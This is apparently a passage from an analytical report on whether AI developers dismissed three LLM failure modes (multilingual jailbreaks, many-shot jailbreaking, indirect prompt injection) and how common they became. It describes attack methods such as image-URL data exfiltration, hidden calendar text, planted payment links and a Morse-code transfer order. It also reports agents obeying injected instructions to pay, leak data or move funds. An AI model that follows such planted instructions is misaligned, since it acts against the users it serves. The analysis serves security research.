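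Anthropic's browser test in September supports the second half of Schneier's view. It covered 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and none did with auto mode.

But zero successes in 110 scenarios would not be surprising even if attacks could succeed in 2% of such scenarios. The testers had also developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise against auto mode might do better, as Shade did after more training.

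People want agents that can read anything, act freely and let what they read guide their actions. The argument against a complete solution is that such an agent will encounter some harmful text that looks just like text it ought to follow. The strict version of CaMeL avoids this by not letting the agent act freely. An agent with a narrow job, such as copying dates from invoices into a calendar, may lose very little under that restriction, but a general assistant can no longer do more than half of its work.

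A developer who wants to sell a general assistant therefore has to assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what a successful injection can reach. Anthropic writes that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Many tasks don't need both abilities. For example, an agent can summarise hotel reviews without access to the user's mailbox.

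## Whether developers dismissed these failures

Developers can leave a failure unfixed without judging it too rare to matter. Their treatment of a failure may be any of five kinds:

- Explicit dismissal: the developer states that the failure does not matter in practice.
- Declared limitation: the developer admits that it has not tested or solved something.
- Exclusion from scope: the developer assigns the problem to another programme, team or company.
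- Known risk accepted at release: the developer has found the failure and releases the product anyway, usually with some safeguards.
- Never considered: nobody at the developer had thought of the failure.

"Never considered" is the hardest to establish, because companies don't publish lists of what they failed to think of.

### Safeguards tested mostly in English

OpenAI specifically acknowledged in GPT-4's system card of March 2023 that its safeguards had "not been robustly tested for multilingual performance." But the error it predicted was excessive caution, in which a safeguard might label harmless text from another language or culture as hateful. Seven months later, Yong and colleagues found that the safeguards were not cautious enough.

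OpenAI tested GPT-4's abilities in more languages than it used to test the model's safeguards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, reproduces exam questions that the company had translated into Swahili, Marathi, Latvian and Welsh, which has 600,000 speakers according to the report. OpenAI was therefore measuring how well the model worked in languages with few speakers before releasing it. Translating a set of harmful requests in the same way would have been little extra work.

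The choice of testers may explain why nobody did this. Most of OpenAI's outside experts had Western ties, and the company acknowledged that its way of finding them "privileges the kinds of risks that are top of mind" among academics and AI companies.

OpenAI also admitted more broadly that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases" and that training on people's attempts to get round them had not fully solved jailbreaks. Both statements were true, but they would have covered almost any later attack, so they deserve little credit as forecasts.

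Yong and colleagues came closest to alleging misjudgement when they wrote in October 2023 that researchers had "underestimated" how well language models understand and produce text in low-resource languages. Earlier work had correctly reported that models perform worse in those languages. A reader could easily have gone further and inferred that a harmful request in Zulu would get no useful answer, but Yong and colleagues do not quote anyone who did. Their main complaint was that testing only in English and other well-supported languages creates an "illusion of safety".

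Researchers gave OpenAI their results before publishing them, so the company knew about the problem from then on. The field was slow to broaden its tests. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (February 2025), on a family of multilingual models, could cite no better earlier multilingual safety test than one that used prompts machine-translated from English.

### Examples in long prompts

There is less evidence on whether developers dismissed many-shot jailbreaking. In the introduction to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI mentioned that training on large amounts of text gives models the ability to learn from a few examples. In April 2024, Anthropic presented many-shot jailbreaking as an example of a harmless-looking improvement that had "unforeseen consequences".

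"Never considered" therefore best fits the period before researchers began to study the attack. This label is tentative because Anthropic made this remark afterwards, and it doesn't show what people at other companies had considered. Anthropic also noted that others had already studied versions with short prompts, as Wei, Wang and Wang had in October 2023. By then, a developer who followed the research could have asked what would happen with more examples.

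After finding the attack, Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing. It wrote that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but that it preferred a solution that kept the benefits of long prompts. Developers later sold models with much longer context windows.

In defending this choice, Anthropic offered reassurance about the attack's severity, not its likelihood. It expected someone else to discover the method soon, if they hadn't already. But it did not think that current models posed "truly catastrophic risks", though it added that future ones might. The argument about severity was reasonable in April 2024, but it applied only to the models of that time, so developers need to make it again for each stronger model.

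### Plugins and the decision to release them

People were discussing indirect prompt injection before ChatGPT could open a web page. On 1 March 2023, after seeing the attack on Bing Chat, Willison (2023) called letting chatbots read text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

Later that month, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. It disclosed that its red teams had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to "perform sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails. This is the clearest case of a known risk accepted at release. OpenAI's wording covers only attacks that come from the plugin itself. The danger Willison had described is broader, because a legitimate browsing plugin can fetch a stranger's malicious page.

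OpenAI argued that a gradual release would let it study real use and improve its safeguards, and it began with a small group from a waiting list. It limited the browsing plugin to requesting pages, which kept the plugin from submitting forms, and conceded that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. The limit did prevent some harmful actions, but Greshake and colleagues had already pointed out in February that a page request can carry a secret to an attacker.

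Others thought OpenAI was moving too fast. On 14 April the Financial Times (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, a member of GPT-4's red team, had warned that plugins could leave humans "out of the loop". Dempsey (2023), in a policy paper that month, called language models particularly vulnerable to prompt injection and wrote that the principles of responsible AI development "seem to have been overridden" in the rush to deploy the models.

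The argument for gradual release holds only if the company acts on what it learns. A test came almost at once, in early April 2023, when Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI. Injected text could make ChatGPT display an image from an attacker's server with the user's private data in the image's address, so loading the image sent the data to the attacker. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026), he found "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". He reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which fixed it in May.

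OpenAI first addressed the ChatGPT data leak vulnerability in December 2023, after about eight months. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023) describes a partial fix that covered ChatGPT's website but not its iPhone app. In the meantime, OpenAI added several features that gave attackers more to steal or more ways to get in. Rehberger had argued earlier that year, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, that a fix in April would have been simple and cheap.

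OpenAI's side of this correspondence is not public, and its staff may have had reasons that Rehberger left out. Still, Microsoft's quick fix makes technical difficulty a weak excuse. Developers could fix the flaw without solving prompt injection, by stopping the software around the model from loading pictures from unknown servers.

If people didn't take injection seriously, the early demonstrations may be part of the reason. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* (2023), Rehberger described most of them, including his own, as "mostly amusing and harmless", such as making Bing Chat talk like a pirate. A product manager who had seen only those might well have dismissed the attack as a prank. This is speculation about OpenAI, whose own red teams had found more serious uses.

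### What bug bounties left out

Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws through programmes called bug bounties. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported on 11 April that OpenAI had launched one that excluded problems with the model's behaviour. Google (2023) published its bounty criteria for AI products that October. In early 2026, Microsoft set rules for an invitation-only contest on its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and OpenAI (2026) added a separate safety bounty on 25 March.

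| Programme | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty (wording of November 2025) | Out of scope; a separate form takes reports. | In scope only with a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. |
| Google, October 2023 | Out of scope in a user's own session; a separate channel takes reports. | In scope if the victim cannot see it and it changes the victim's account or assets. |
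| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | Offensive or inaccurate content is normally out of scope; researchers can report it through the same portal as vulnerabilities. | Normally out of scope if it affects only the attacker. |
| OpenAI's safety bounty, March 2026 | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns on harms such as biological weapons. | In scope if a third party can hijack an agent at least 50% of the time. |

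Under these rules, a researcher would normally have earned nothing for getting GPT-4 to answer harmful requests in Zulu or for many-shot jailbreaking.

OpenAI's rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd exclude model safety problems, reasonably explaining that they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Engineers can repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, but teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in Zulu takes new training data and may affect other behaviour. The exclusion also doesn't show how often OpenAI expected jailbreaks to happen, since a company could exclude them after receiving too many reports.

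Excluding injections that affect only the attacker also makes sense, since someone who tricks their own assistant into talking like a pirate harms nobody. The reasoning is weaker for jailbreaks, because someone who gets help with a weapon in a private session may use the weapon on other people. That is a reason to have another channel for reporting jailbreaks, and both Google and OpenAI had one.

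Some of the rules do contain plausibility judgements. Google excluded certain misclassifications by its models if they did not pose a "compelling attack scenario". Microsoft excluded flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". In its 2026 programme, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm" for agent failures outside the listed categories. Companies need some way to filter individual reports, and none of these rules excludes a whole class of failure as implausible, though an unimaginative reviewer could use them that way.

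OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injection is harder to defend as a measure of risk. It makes reports easier to check, because engineers can reproduce the attack in a few tries. But an injection that usually fails can still do harm if the attacker emails it to enough agents, and the threshold gives researchers less reason to report such attacks.

### Reports that vendors turned away

By 2025, all the large developers acknowledged that indirect prompt injection was a security problem. In July, Microsoft (2025) described it as "challenging to mitigate". But companies kept rejecting individual reports, for several reasons.

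On 25 October 2025, Rehberger reported to Anthropic that injected text could make Claude upload a user's private files to an attacker's account, through an Anthropic service that Claude's default network settings allowed it to reach. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it considered this a model safety issue. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such data theft was in scope and blamed the rejection on a mistake in its process.

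Anthropic was right to reverse its rejection of the report. Claude's tendency to follow the injected text may be a model safety issue, but the files got out through an ordinary security flaw. Rehberger suggested letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Before it rejected the report, Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary. The company had therefore already accepted the risk.

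Google gave a different reason for declining to fix a flaw in its Gemini assistant that the security company FireTail had reported. An attacker could put characters in a calendar invitation that Gemini would read but the user could not see. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that this "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) dates the refusal to October 2025.

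Google's argument has some merit, since anyone can write lies in an invitation without hiding them. But users can examine a visible lie, and they had no way to see the text that Gemini passed on here. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni explains that an attacker could change the organiser's name and the meeting link that Gemini read, even if the recipient never accepted the invitation. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, so a defence was clearly possible. Google's response comes close to an explicit dismissal, but Google argued that the flaw added little to existing dangers, not that nobody would use it.

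In November 2025 Google turned away reports of security problems in Antigravity, its new AI code editor, because it already knew about them. Willison noted that Google listed data theft and malicious code execution through injections in the editor's browser agent as "known issues", which were ineligible for rewards. One researcher said that Google had classed a report as "intended behavior". PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* says that Google's approach was to issue a disclaimer about the risks.

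Companies normally refuse to pay twice for the same discovery, and Google said it was working on fixes, but labeling the flaws "known issues" did not protect people using the editor. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, and Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (2025) reports that Antigravity launched with flaws Rehberger had described to Windsurf in May. He also found that Google began documenting the problems publicly only after researchers started reporting them, and guessed that its security team "was caught a bit off guard". If so, Google may have accepted a risk that its own reviewers had not examined. It did fix at least one later injection flaw that let attackers run code, as *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”* reported in April 2026.

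Microsoft's decisions depended mostly on whether an attack could harm someone other than the attacker. In January 2026 the engineer John Russell published four problems with Copilot, including injections that revealed its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed his cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Under Microsoft's contest rules of February 2026, attempts to extract the system prompt also typically earn no award.

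Microsoft took attacks on other people's data more seriously. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, a Copilot vulnerability found by Aim Security, whose researchers traced it to a fundamental design flaw in AI agents. In the same month as the dispute with Russell, Microsoft fixed Reprompt, an attack in which a malicious link hijacked a user's Copilot session, according to Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026). OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed another attack that used a crafted link in August 2026.

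This position is fairly consistent and defensible for deciding what to repair first. It could still lead a company to ignore a harmless demonstration of a weakness that someone later uses to do damage. Russell tried the same methods on Claude, which refused them all, so Microsoft could probably have done more.

OpenAI had long accepted that Rehberger's image trick could leak data, but had not fixed the problem everywhere. PromptArmor found that the page where outside developers read their applications' conversation logs also loaded images from attackers' servers. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published its article.

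### Few explicit dismissals

No developer called any of the three failures exotic in these statements, or argued that it would be too rare to matter. Google's refusal over Gemini and Microsoft's reply to Russell come closest to explicit dismissals, but both concerned particular reports. By then, both companies had known about prompt injection for years and were offering money for other examples of it. If anything, Google rejected the Antigravity reports because the attack was already familiar.

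Even if a company's choices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements, OpenAI's choice to test GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English has several possible explanations. Its staff may have thought that few people would make harmful requests in Zulu, they may have been short of time or Zulu speakers, or the question may never have come up. OpenAI's account of how it chose its testers makes the last explanation quite likely, though only people who were there could confirm it.

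"Dismissed as exotic" therefore overstates what the public record shows. OpenAI can fairly be criticized for releasing GPT-4 with a gap in its language testing that it disclosed but did not fill. Many-shot jailbreaking seems to have surprised developers, who then kept long context windows because customers wanted them. The case against OpenAI is strongest on prompt injection, because it knew about the attack before releasing plugins and, by Rehberger's account, went eight months without making an easy fix.

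## Whether these failures became common

OpenAI and its competitors knew about prompt injection by the time they sold agents, but an attack can be well known and still be rare. Whether a failure became common also depends on what one counts. Four counts matter here:

- Exposure is how often the conditions for the failure hold. An agent that reads a stranger's email is exposed to prompt injection even if the email is harmless.
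- Attempts are inputs that someone made in order to cause the failure.
- Successes are the times in real use when the model does what its developer meant to prevent. In low-resource languages this can happen without any attempt, because a Zulu speaker may get a dangerous answer to a sincere question.
- Harm is what people lose as a result, such as money, private data or their safety.

By late 2026, exposure to all three failures was high. Attempts were well documented only for prompt injection, and even there few successes or losses had been confirmed.

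| Count | Low-resource languages | Many-shot jailbreaking | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | High. Over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, though many of those languages are well supported. | High. Several large developers sell context windows of a million tokens. | High. Agents routinely read web pages, emails and shared files. |
| Attempts | Attackers sometimes translate their instructions, mostly into widely used languages. | Laboratory tests cannot show this. | Thousands of web pages, and up to about one résumé in 1,000 in one large collection. |
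| Successes in real use | Laboratory tests suggest some, with large differences between models. | Laboratory tests cannot show this. | A few confirmed cases, and no overall count. |
| Harm | Only users and companies with conversation logs could see it. | Only users and companies with conversation logs could see it. | Two thefts in May 2026, of about $370,000 in total. |

The table partly reflects what outsiders can see. Researchers can find prompt injections planted on public web pages, but a jailbreak happens in a private conversation that only the user and the company can read. The better evidence for prompt injection therefore doesn't prove that people attempt it more often than jailbreaks.

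### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues made the largest count of attempts, searching about half of the October 2025 edition of the web archive Common Crawl. In 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The researchers found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They searched for telltale phrases, so these cases add examples but don't show how common injections are.

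The researchers began with phrases from earlier studies and security reports, such as commands to disregard previous instructions. They swapped in synonyms to get 3,963 search phrases, and a program searched each page for all of them. Two reviewers then checked the matches in groups of similar ones and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system.

This kind of search misses instructions in unfamiliar wording, in languages other than English, in scrambled text or in pictures. It also misses pages behind a login and sites that show the malicious text only to AI agents, so the researchers call their count a lower bound. They report that 99% of the injections directly override the model's task, but a search for override phrases would be expected to find mostly injections of that type. It would miss forged facts like those that fooled GPT-5.2 in Choi and colleagues' tests, because they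 would not match any of the phrases.

Site owners had planted 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Another 18% were in material that others place on a platform, such as job adverts. Comments and other contributions from visitors accounted for only 220 cases, or 1.8%. This small group includes a standard example of the attack, in which a hotel reviewer plants an instruction on someone else's page.

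The owners' aims also differed from what most people would expect of attackers. One injection can count towards several of the aims below.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
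| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The most common injection told the AI system to return random numbers. Many of the page owners probably wanted to keep companies from copying their pages to train or run AI systems, and had little interest in harming anyone's assistant. Their instructions still count as indirect prompt injection, because a third party is trying to redirect a model that someone else is using, but they are poor evidence that criminals had adopted the method.

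The number of injections also exaggerates how many people were involved. Of the 363 wordings, 54 made up 95% of cases. Five of the ten most widespread wordings appeared on no more than six hosts in total, yet they accounted for 28% of injections. An owner can add hundreds of cases by editing one site-wide template, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many people do this.

The researchers also looked up copies of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, and 66% of the archived copies already had an injection. Those copies date from around October 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first agent, so the owners must have had scrapers and chatbots in mind. The check only covered pages that still had an injection in 2025, so it can't show whether the total was growing.

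These injections would rarely have worked. In the researchers' summarising tests, models obeyed 3.9% of them when the page was given as plain text and even fewer when it kept its structure. Part of that drop came from errors. When the input was the full server response, 26% of trials ended in an error because the text was too long for some of the models. The researchers tested only summarising, and an agent with tools might obey more or fewer injections.

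### What security companies reported

In April 2026 Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, using several monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place on the page, and had people check the results. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase doesn't show how common they were.

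Most of the injections Google found were unsophisticated. They included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to promote a business, and traps for unwanted bots, one of which lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most of those looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

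In the same post, Google wrote that such attacks "were considered exotic and difficult" in the past, but it did not say who considered them so. The sentence comes in a passage about how attackers weigh costs against benefits, so it may describe the attackers' view rather than the developers'. Google expected the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents had become more valuable targets and attackers had begun to automate their work.

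Three companies also published findings in 2026. They sell protection against these attacks, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, but their examples are useful because they come from live websites.

In March, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents*. In 28.6% of the cases the team detected, the aim was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% aimed to destroy data, and 9.5% to get past an AI content moderator. Unit 42 rated each attack's severity by the attacker's apparent aim, because defenders have little information about which attacks work. Hidden text telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

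Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advert for "military glasses" with a fake discount. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live sites found by the security company Forcepoint. One contained step-by-step directions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained an instruction to delete what looked like a backup directory. Others contained requests for a poem about corn or text meant to fill summaries with the word "cows". Sewani showed the text of the injections but did not show any agent obeying them.

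Sewani suspected organised tooling because several sites used similar wording. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reused wording but no evidence of coordination, and people can copy a famous phrase independently. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The companies' lists also overlap, so adding the reports together would count some attempts twice. The site with the $5,000 payment had been on Unit 42's list a month earlier, and another site on that list appears in Zscaler's July report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

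Unlike the other two, Zscaler also tested whether models would follow instructions hidden on web pages. One fraudulent site posed as documentation for a Python package. It contained text, hidden from human readers, with a payment link and a message that AI agents needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

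The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and told AI systems to rank it as the official site. No model accepted the fake when the real site was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other source.

Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result of a sandbox test. The sites were real and were intended to steal, but no customer's agent paid anything in the experiment. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount listed on the site, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person, because human visitors saw the same payment options.

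OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses, although Zscaler did not show any. Anyone who measured harm by counting such entries would include these unproven losses.

### Hidden text in résumés

Injection is much more common where the writer expects software to read the text and has something to gain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruiting software. One of their two detectors looked for text that was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, then used a language model to check whether it was there to manipulate the screening. The other compared an image of each page with the text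 that software extracts from it.

About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text meant to influence the screening. More than 90% of these injections only added keywords, such as a list of skills. That leaves fewer than about 200 résumés, or at most one in 1,000, with hidden instructions for a model.

Even that smaller figure could be around 100 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages, so the web page rate would have been a very bad guide to how common injections are in résumés. The difference makes sense because most website owners gain nothing by misleading an AI system, while a job applicant can hide a line of white text in seconds and may get an interview as a result.

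The hidden keywords are harder to classify. They resemble the forged facts in Choi and colleagues' attacks because they mislead the model without giving it an instruction. But half of this evidence comes from applications made over six and a half years, and some applicants were probably trying to fool older software that only matched keywords, so I would not count all of them as attacks on language models.

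The trend also depends on whether one measures the number of résumés with hidden text or their share of all résumés. The share rose sharply at points in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number kept growing because employers received more applications. Employers can use the number to estimate how much hidden text their software will face, while the share is better for studying applicants' honesty.

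### Thefts through a trading bot

The clearest losses involve Bankr, a bot that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that in early May 2026 someone used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to take about $200,000 through Bankr. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which gave Grok permission to make transfers through Bankr. They then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens. The bot carried it out, and the attacker sold the tokens.

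This attack falls somewhere between a jailbreak and an indirect injection, because the attacker wrote to Grok directly but Bankr's bot received its order in text that Grok had passed on. The Morse code recalls the Base64 requests that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023, and it probably helped to hide the transfer from filters. This kind of encoding had looked like a laboratory curiosity, but it became worth using once attackers could steal money with it.

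About two weeks later, Bankr confirmed that it had lost funds from 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* put the loss at $170,000 or more and reported that Bankr promised full refunds.

The cause of this second theft is less certain than the loss. Bankr described it as social engineering. Yu Xian, co-founder of the security company SlowMist, attributed it to Bankr's bot trusting messages from Grok. But he was quoting a reply from the bot, and a chatbot's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence. The Merkle also mentions Morse code, which may be a detail from the first theft. If Yu Xian is right, the same weakness was still exploitable two weeks after someone had publicly used it to steal $200,000.

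### Demonstrations and tools for sale

Many other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) analyses six public attacks on real systems, in which researchers hid instructions in places such as a bug report, a spreadsheet cell and a PDF. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July. Such work proves that a product was vulnerable on a certain date, but not how often criminals tried the same thing. The number of published demonstrations depends mostly on how many researchers are looking for vulnerabilities.

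Demonstrations are better evidence of exposure. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw that their security company, Blue41, found while testing the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Anyone able to send a customer €0.02 could write instructions to the assistant in the transfer's description. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant would read the description and could then present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

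Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by another company that sells security products, found criminals on closed forums developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, including through calendar invitations. Cybersecurity Dive gave the price as $150 a month. A tool at that price would let people with little skill attempt the attack. But the adverts don't show that anyone bought the tools, and sellers on such forums have good reason to exaggerate what their tools can do.

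### Languages in ordinary use and in attacks

For low-resource languages, the number of people exposed to the failure is the easiest figure to establish. Large numbers of people write to ChatGPT in languages such as Burmese and Uzbek, which have far less text online than English. Almost all of them are presumably asking about homework, recipes or work, but when the few others ask something dangerous, the model's safety training may not work in their language.

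User numbers do not measure how many harmful questions people ask ChatGPT in Burmese or how many of those it answers. OpenAI could find out by sampling conversations in each language and having native speakers judge the answers. Harmful answers do not appear on the public web, and a person who asked how to hide self-harm is unlikely to report the chatbot for replying, so outsiders cannot find out how common these answers are.

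A little evidence about deliberate attacks comes from Unit 42, which found that multilingual instructions made up 2.1% of the persuasion and disguise methods it saw in web injections. The military-glasses page repeated its command in languages including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Models handle French and Chinese well, and the scammer was apparently hoping to avoid filters that look for English phrases. Yong and colleagues tested a different use of translation, which exploits weak safety training in languages with little available text.

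The 2.1% figure also covers only web pages that were already under suspicion, so it can't be used to estimate how many people translate harmful requests before typing them into a chatbot. Evidence from criminal forums can't support such an estimate either. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January 2026 to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. This suggests that criminals want people who can control these models, but it doesn't establish that they want people who can do so in languages such as Zulu.

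### Long prompts outside the laboratory

Many-shot jailbreaking is documented mainly as a laboratory attack. Anthropic, Wei and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all ran it themselves on models they chose. Their results show what an attacker could do, but do not measure how many people have used the attack on deployed products.

The conditions for the attack have become common, since customers now send very long prompts for ordinary reasons. If Kim and colleagues are right about the effect of length alone, some of these customers may be exposed without intending an attack, though the risk is probably much smaller when the prompt contains no malicious instruction.

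Attackers may have had easier options. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of the persuasion and disguise methods were plain social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator or presenting the instruction as a security update. Those injections came from web pages, and users who jailbreak chatbots may behave differently. Still, it would be odd for many of them to assemble hundreds of harmful examples when a gradual conversation works better on some of the same models.

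A company could check its own logs for this attack more easily than for harmful requests in Zulu, because software can search for a long run of invented exchanges in a single request without understanding much of the content. Published results from such a search would be better evidence of whether people use the attack than any of the laboratory results, even if the search found almost nothing.

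## How a rare failure becomes frequent

A company that searched its logs for many-shot prompts and found almost none would know how common the attack was while it kept those logs. The answer could be out of date a year later, because the number of failures depends on three quantities that can all change:

expected failures = N × q × p

- N is the number of inputs the model receives in some period, such as a day.
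- q is the share of those inputs that are of the risky kind, such as harmful requests in Zulu.
- p is the chance that the model fails on an input of that kind.

The expected number of failures is the number of messages multiplied by the share that are risky and by the model's failure rate on those. Someone who judges a failure implausible is claiming that this product is too small to matter, based on the values at the time. If a chatbot receives a million messages a day, one in a million is risky, and the model fails on 10% of those, the developer should expect one failure every ten days. If all three quantities then grow fivefold, failures become 125 times as frequent, or about 12 a day. A developer who noticed only one of the changes would have predicted one failure every two days.

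The number of messages in low-resource languages grew with ChatGPT's user base. Their share of all messages probably rose too, although outsiders can't count the harmful requests among them. The chance that a model would help with such a request rose and then fell. It must have been close to zero for models that could not read Zulu. GPT-4 could read Zulu and answered 53% of harmful requests in it, while GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on only 1% in isiXhosa, a related language.

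Many-shot jailbreaking was impossible while context windows were too short to hold the prompt. Longer windows made the attack possible and also more likely to succeed, because its success rate rises with the number of examples in the prompt. Developers have since reduced the success rate of the standard version, but it is unknown how often the attack has been used in deployment.

For indirect prompt injection, the number of exposures (N) jumped when agents began to browse, since one user request can lead an agent to open dozens of pages. Meanwhile, the chance that an attack succeeds (p) fell. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%, and it later put the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 1%. These tests may not be strictly comparable, but if agents encountered 24 times as many attacks, even a fall from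 23.6% to 1% would not reduce the number that succeeded.

The formula gives the number of failures, not their severity. An agent that can spend money may do far more damage with one failure than a chatbot does with a thousand, so a developer who adds a payment tool should review the judgement even if N, q and p stay the same.

### A million agents reading the web

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in their web crawl, which gives a q of about eight per million. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every 1,240 days, or more than three years, so its user could reasonably regard the problem as exotic.

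If a company ran a million such agents, together they would read 100 million pages a day, about 800 of which would contain injections. If the agents obeyed 1% of those injections, about eight agents a day would follow injected instructions. Anthropic wrote that its own 1% figure "still represents meaningful risk".

The result depends heavily on p. In Khodayari and colleagues' summarising tests, closed-source models obeyed 0.6% of injections and small open models obeyed 4.2%. At those rates, about five or 34 agents a day would fail. Failures can also be concentrated in a few agents, which an average rate doesn't show. If one agent in ten ran on a small open model and the rest on closed-source ones, the small models would account for about 44% of the failures.

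Crawled pages are a poor sample of what agents read because agents do not choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so an agent that mostly visits popular sites would meet fewer injections than the example assumes. But rates were higher than usual on some popular job and shopping sites, where there are many tasks for agents to do.

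The crawl also leaves out much of what agents read. Google says it misses most social media because it has no pages behind a login. It contains no private emails or shared documents, where an attacker can choose the victim.

Injections are also clustered. The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, so an agent working through one of those sites might encounter dozens in an afternoon, even if most agents encountered none. Injections can also be much more common in other material than in web pages. Up to one résumé in 1,000 in the hireEZ collection contained hidden instructions, so a hiring agent that read 100 a day could encounter one as often as every ten days.

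Most of the eight obeyed instructions would do little harm. Site owners mainly wanted to spoil an AI system's output or protect their content. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. If agents obeyed every type of injection equally often, a million agents would follow an instruction to extract secrets about once in five months. The example therefore shows reasonably well how a tiny share of pages adds up, but it is a poor estimate of how much data criminals steal.

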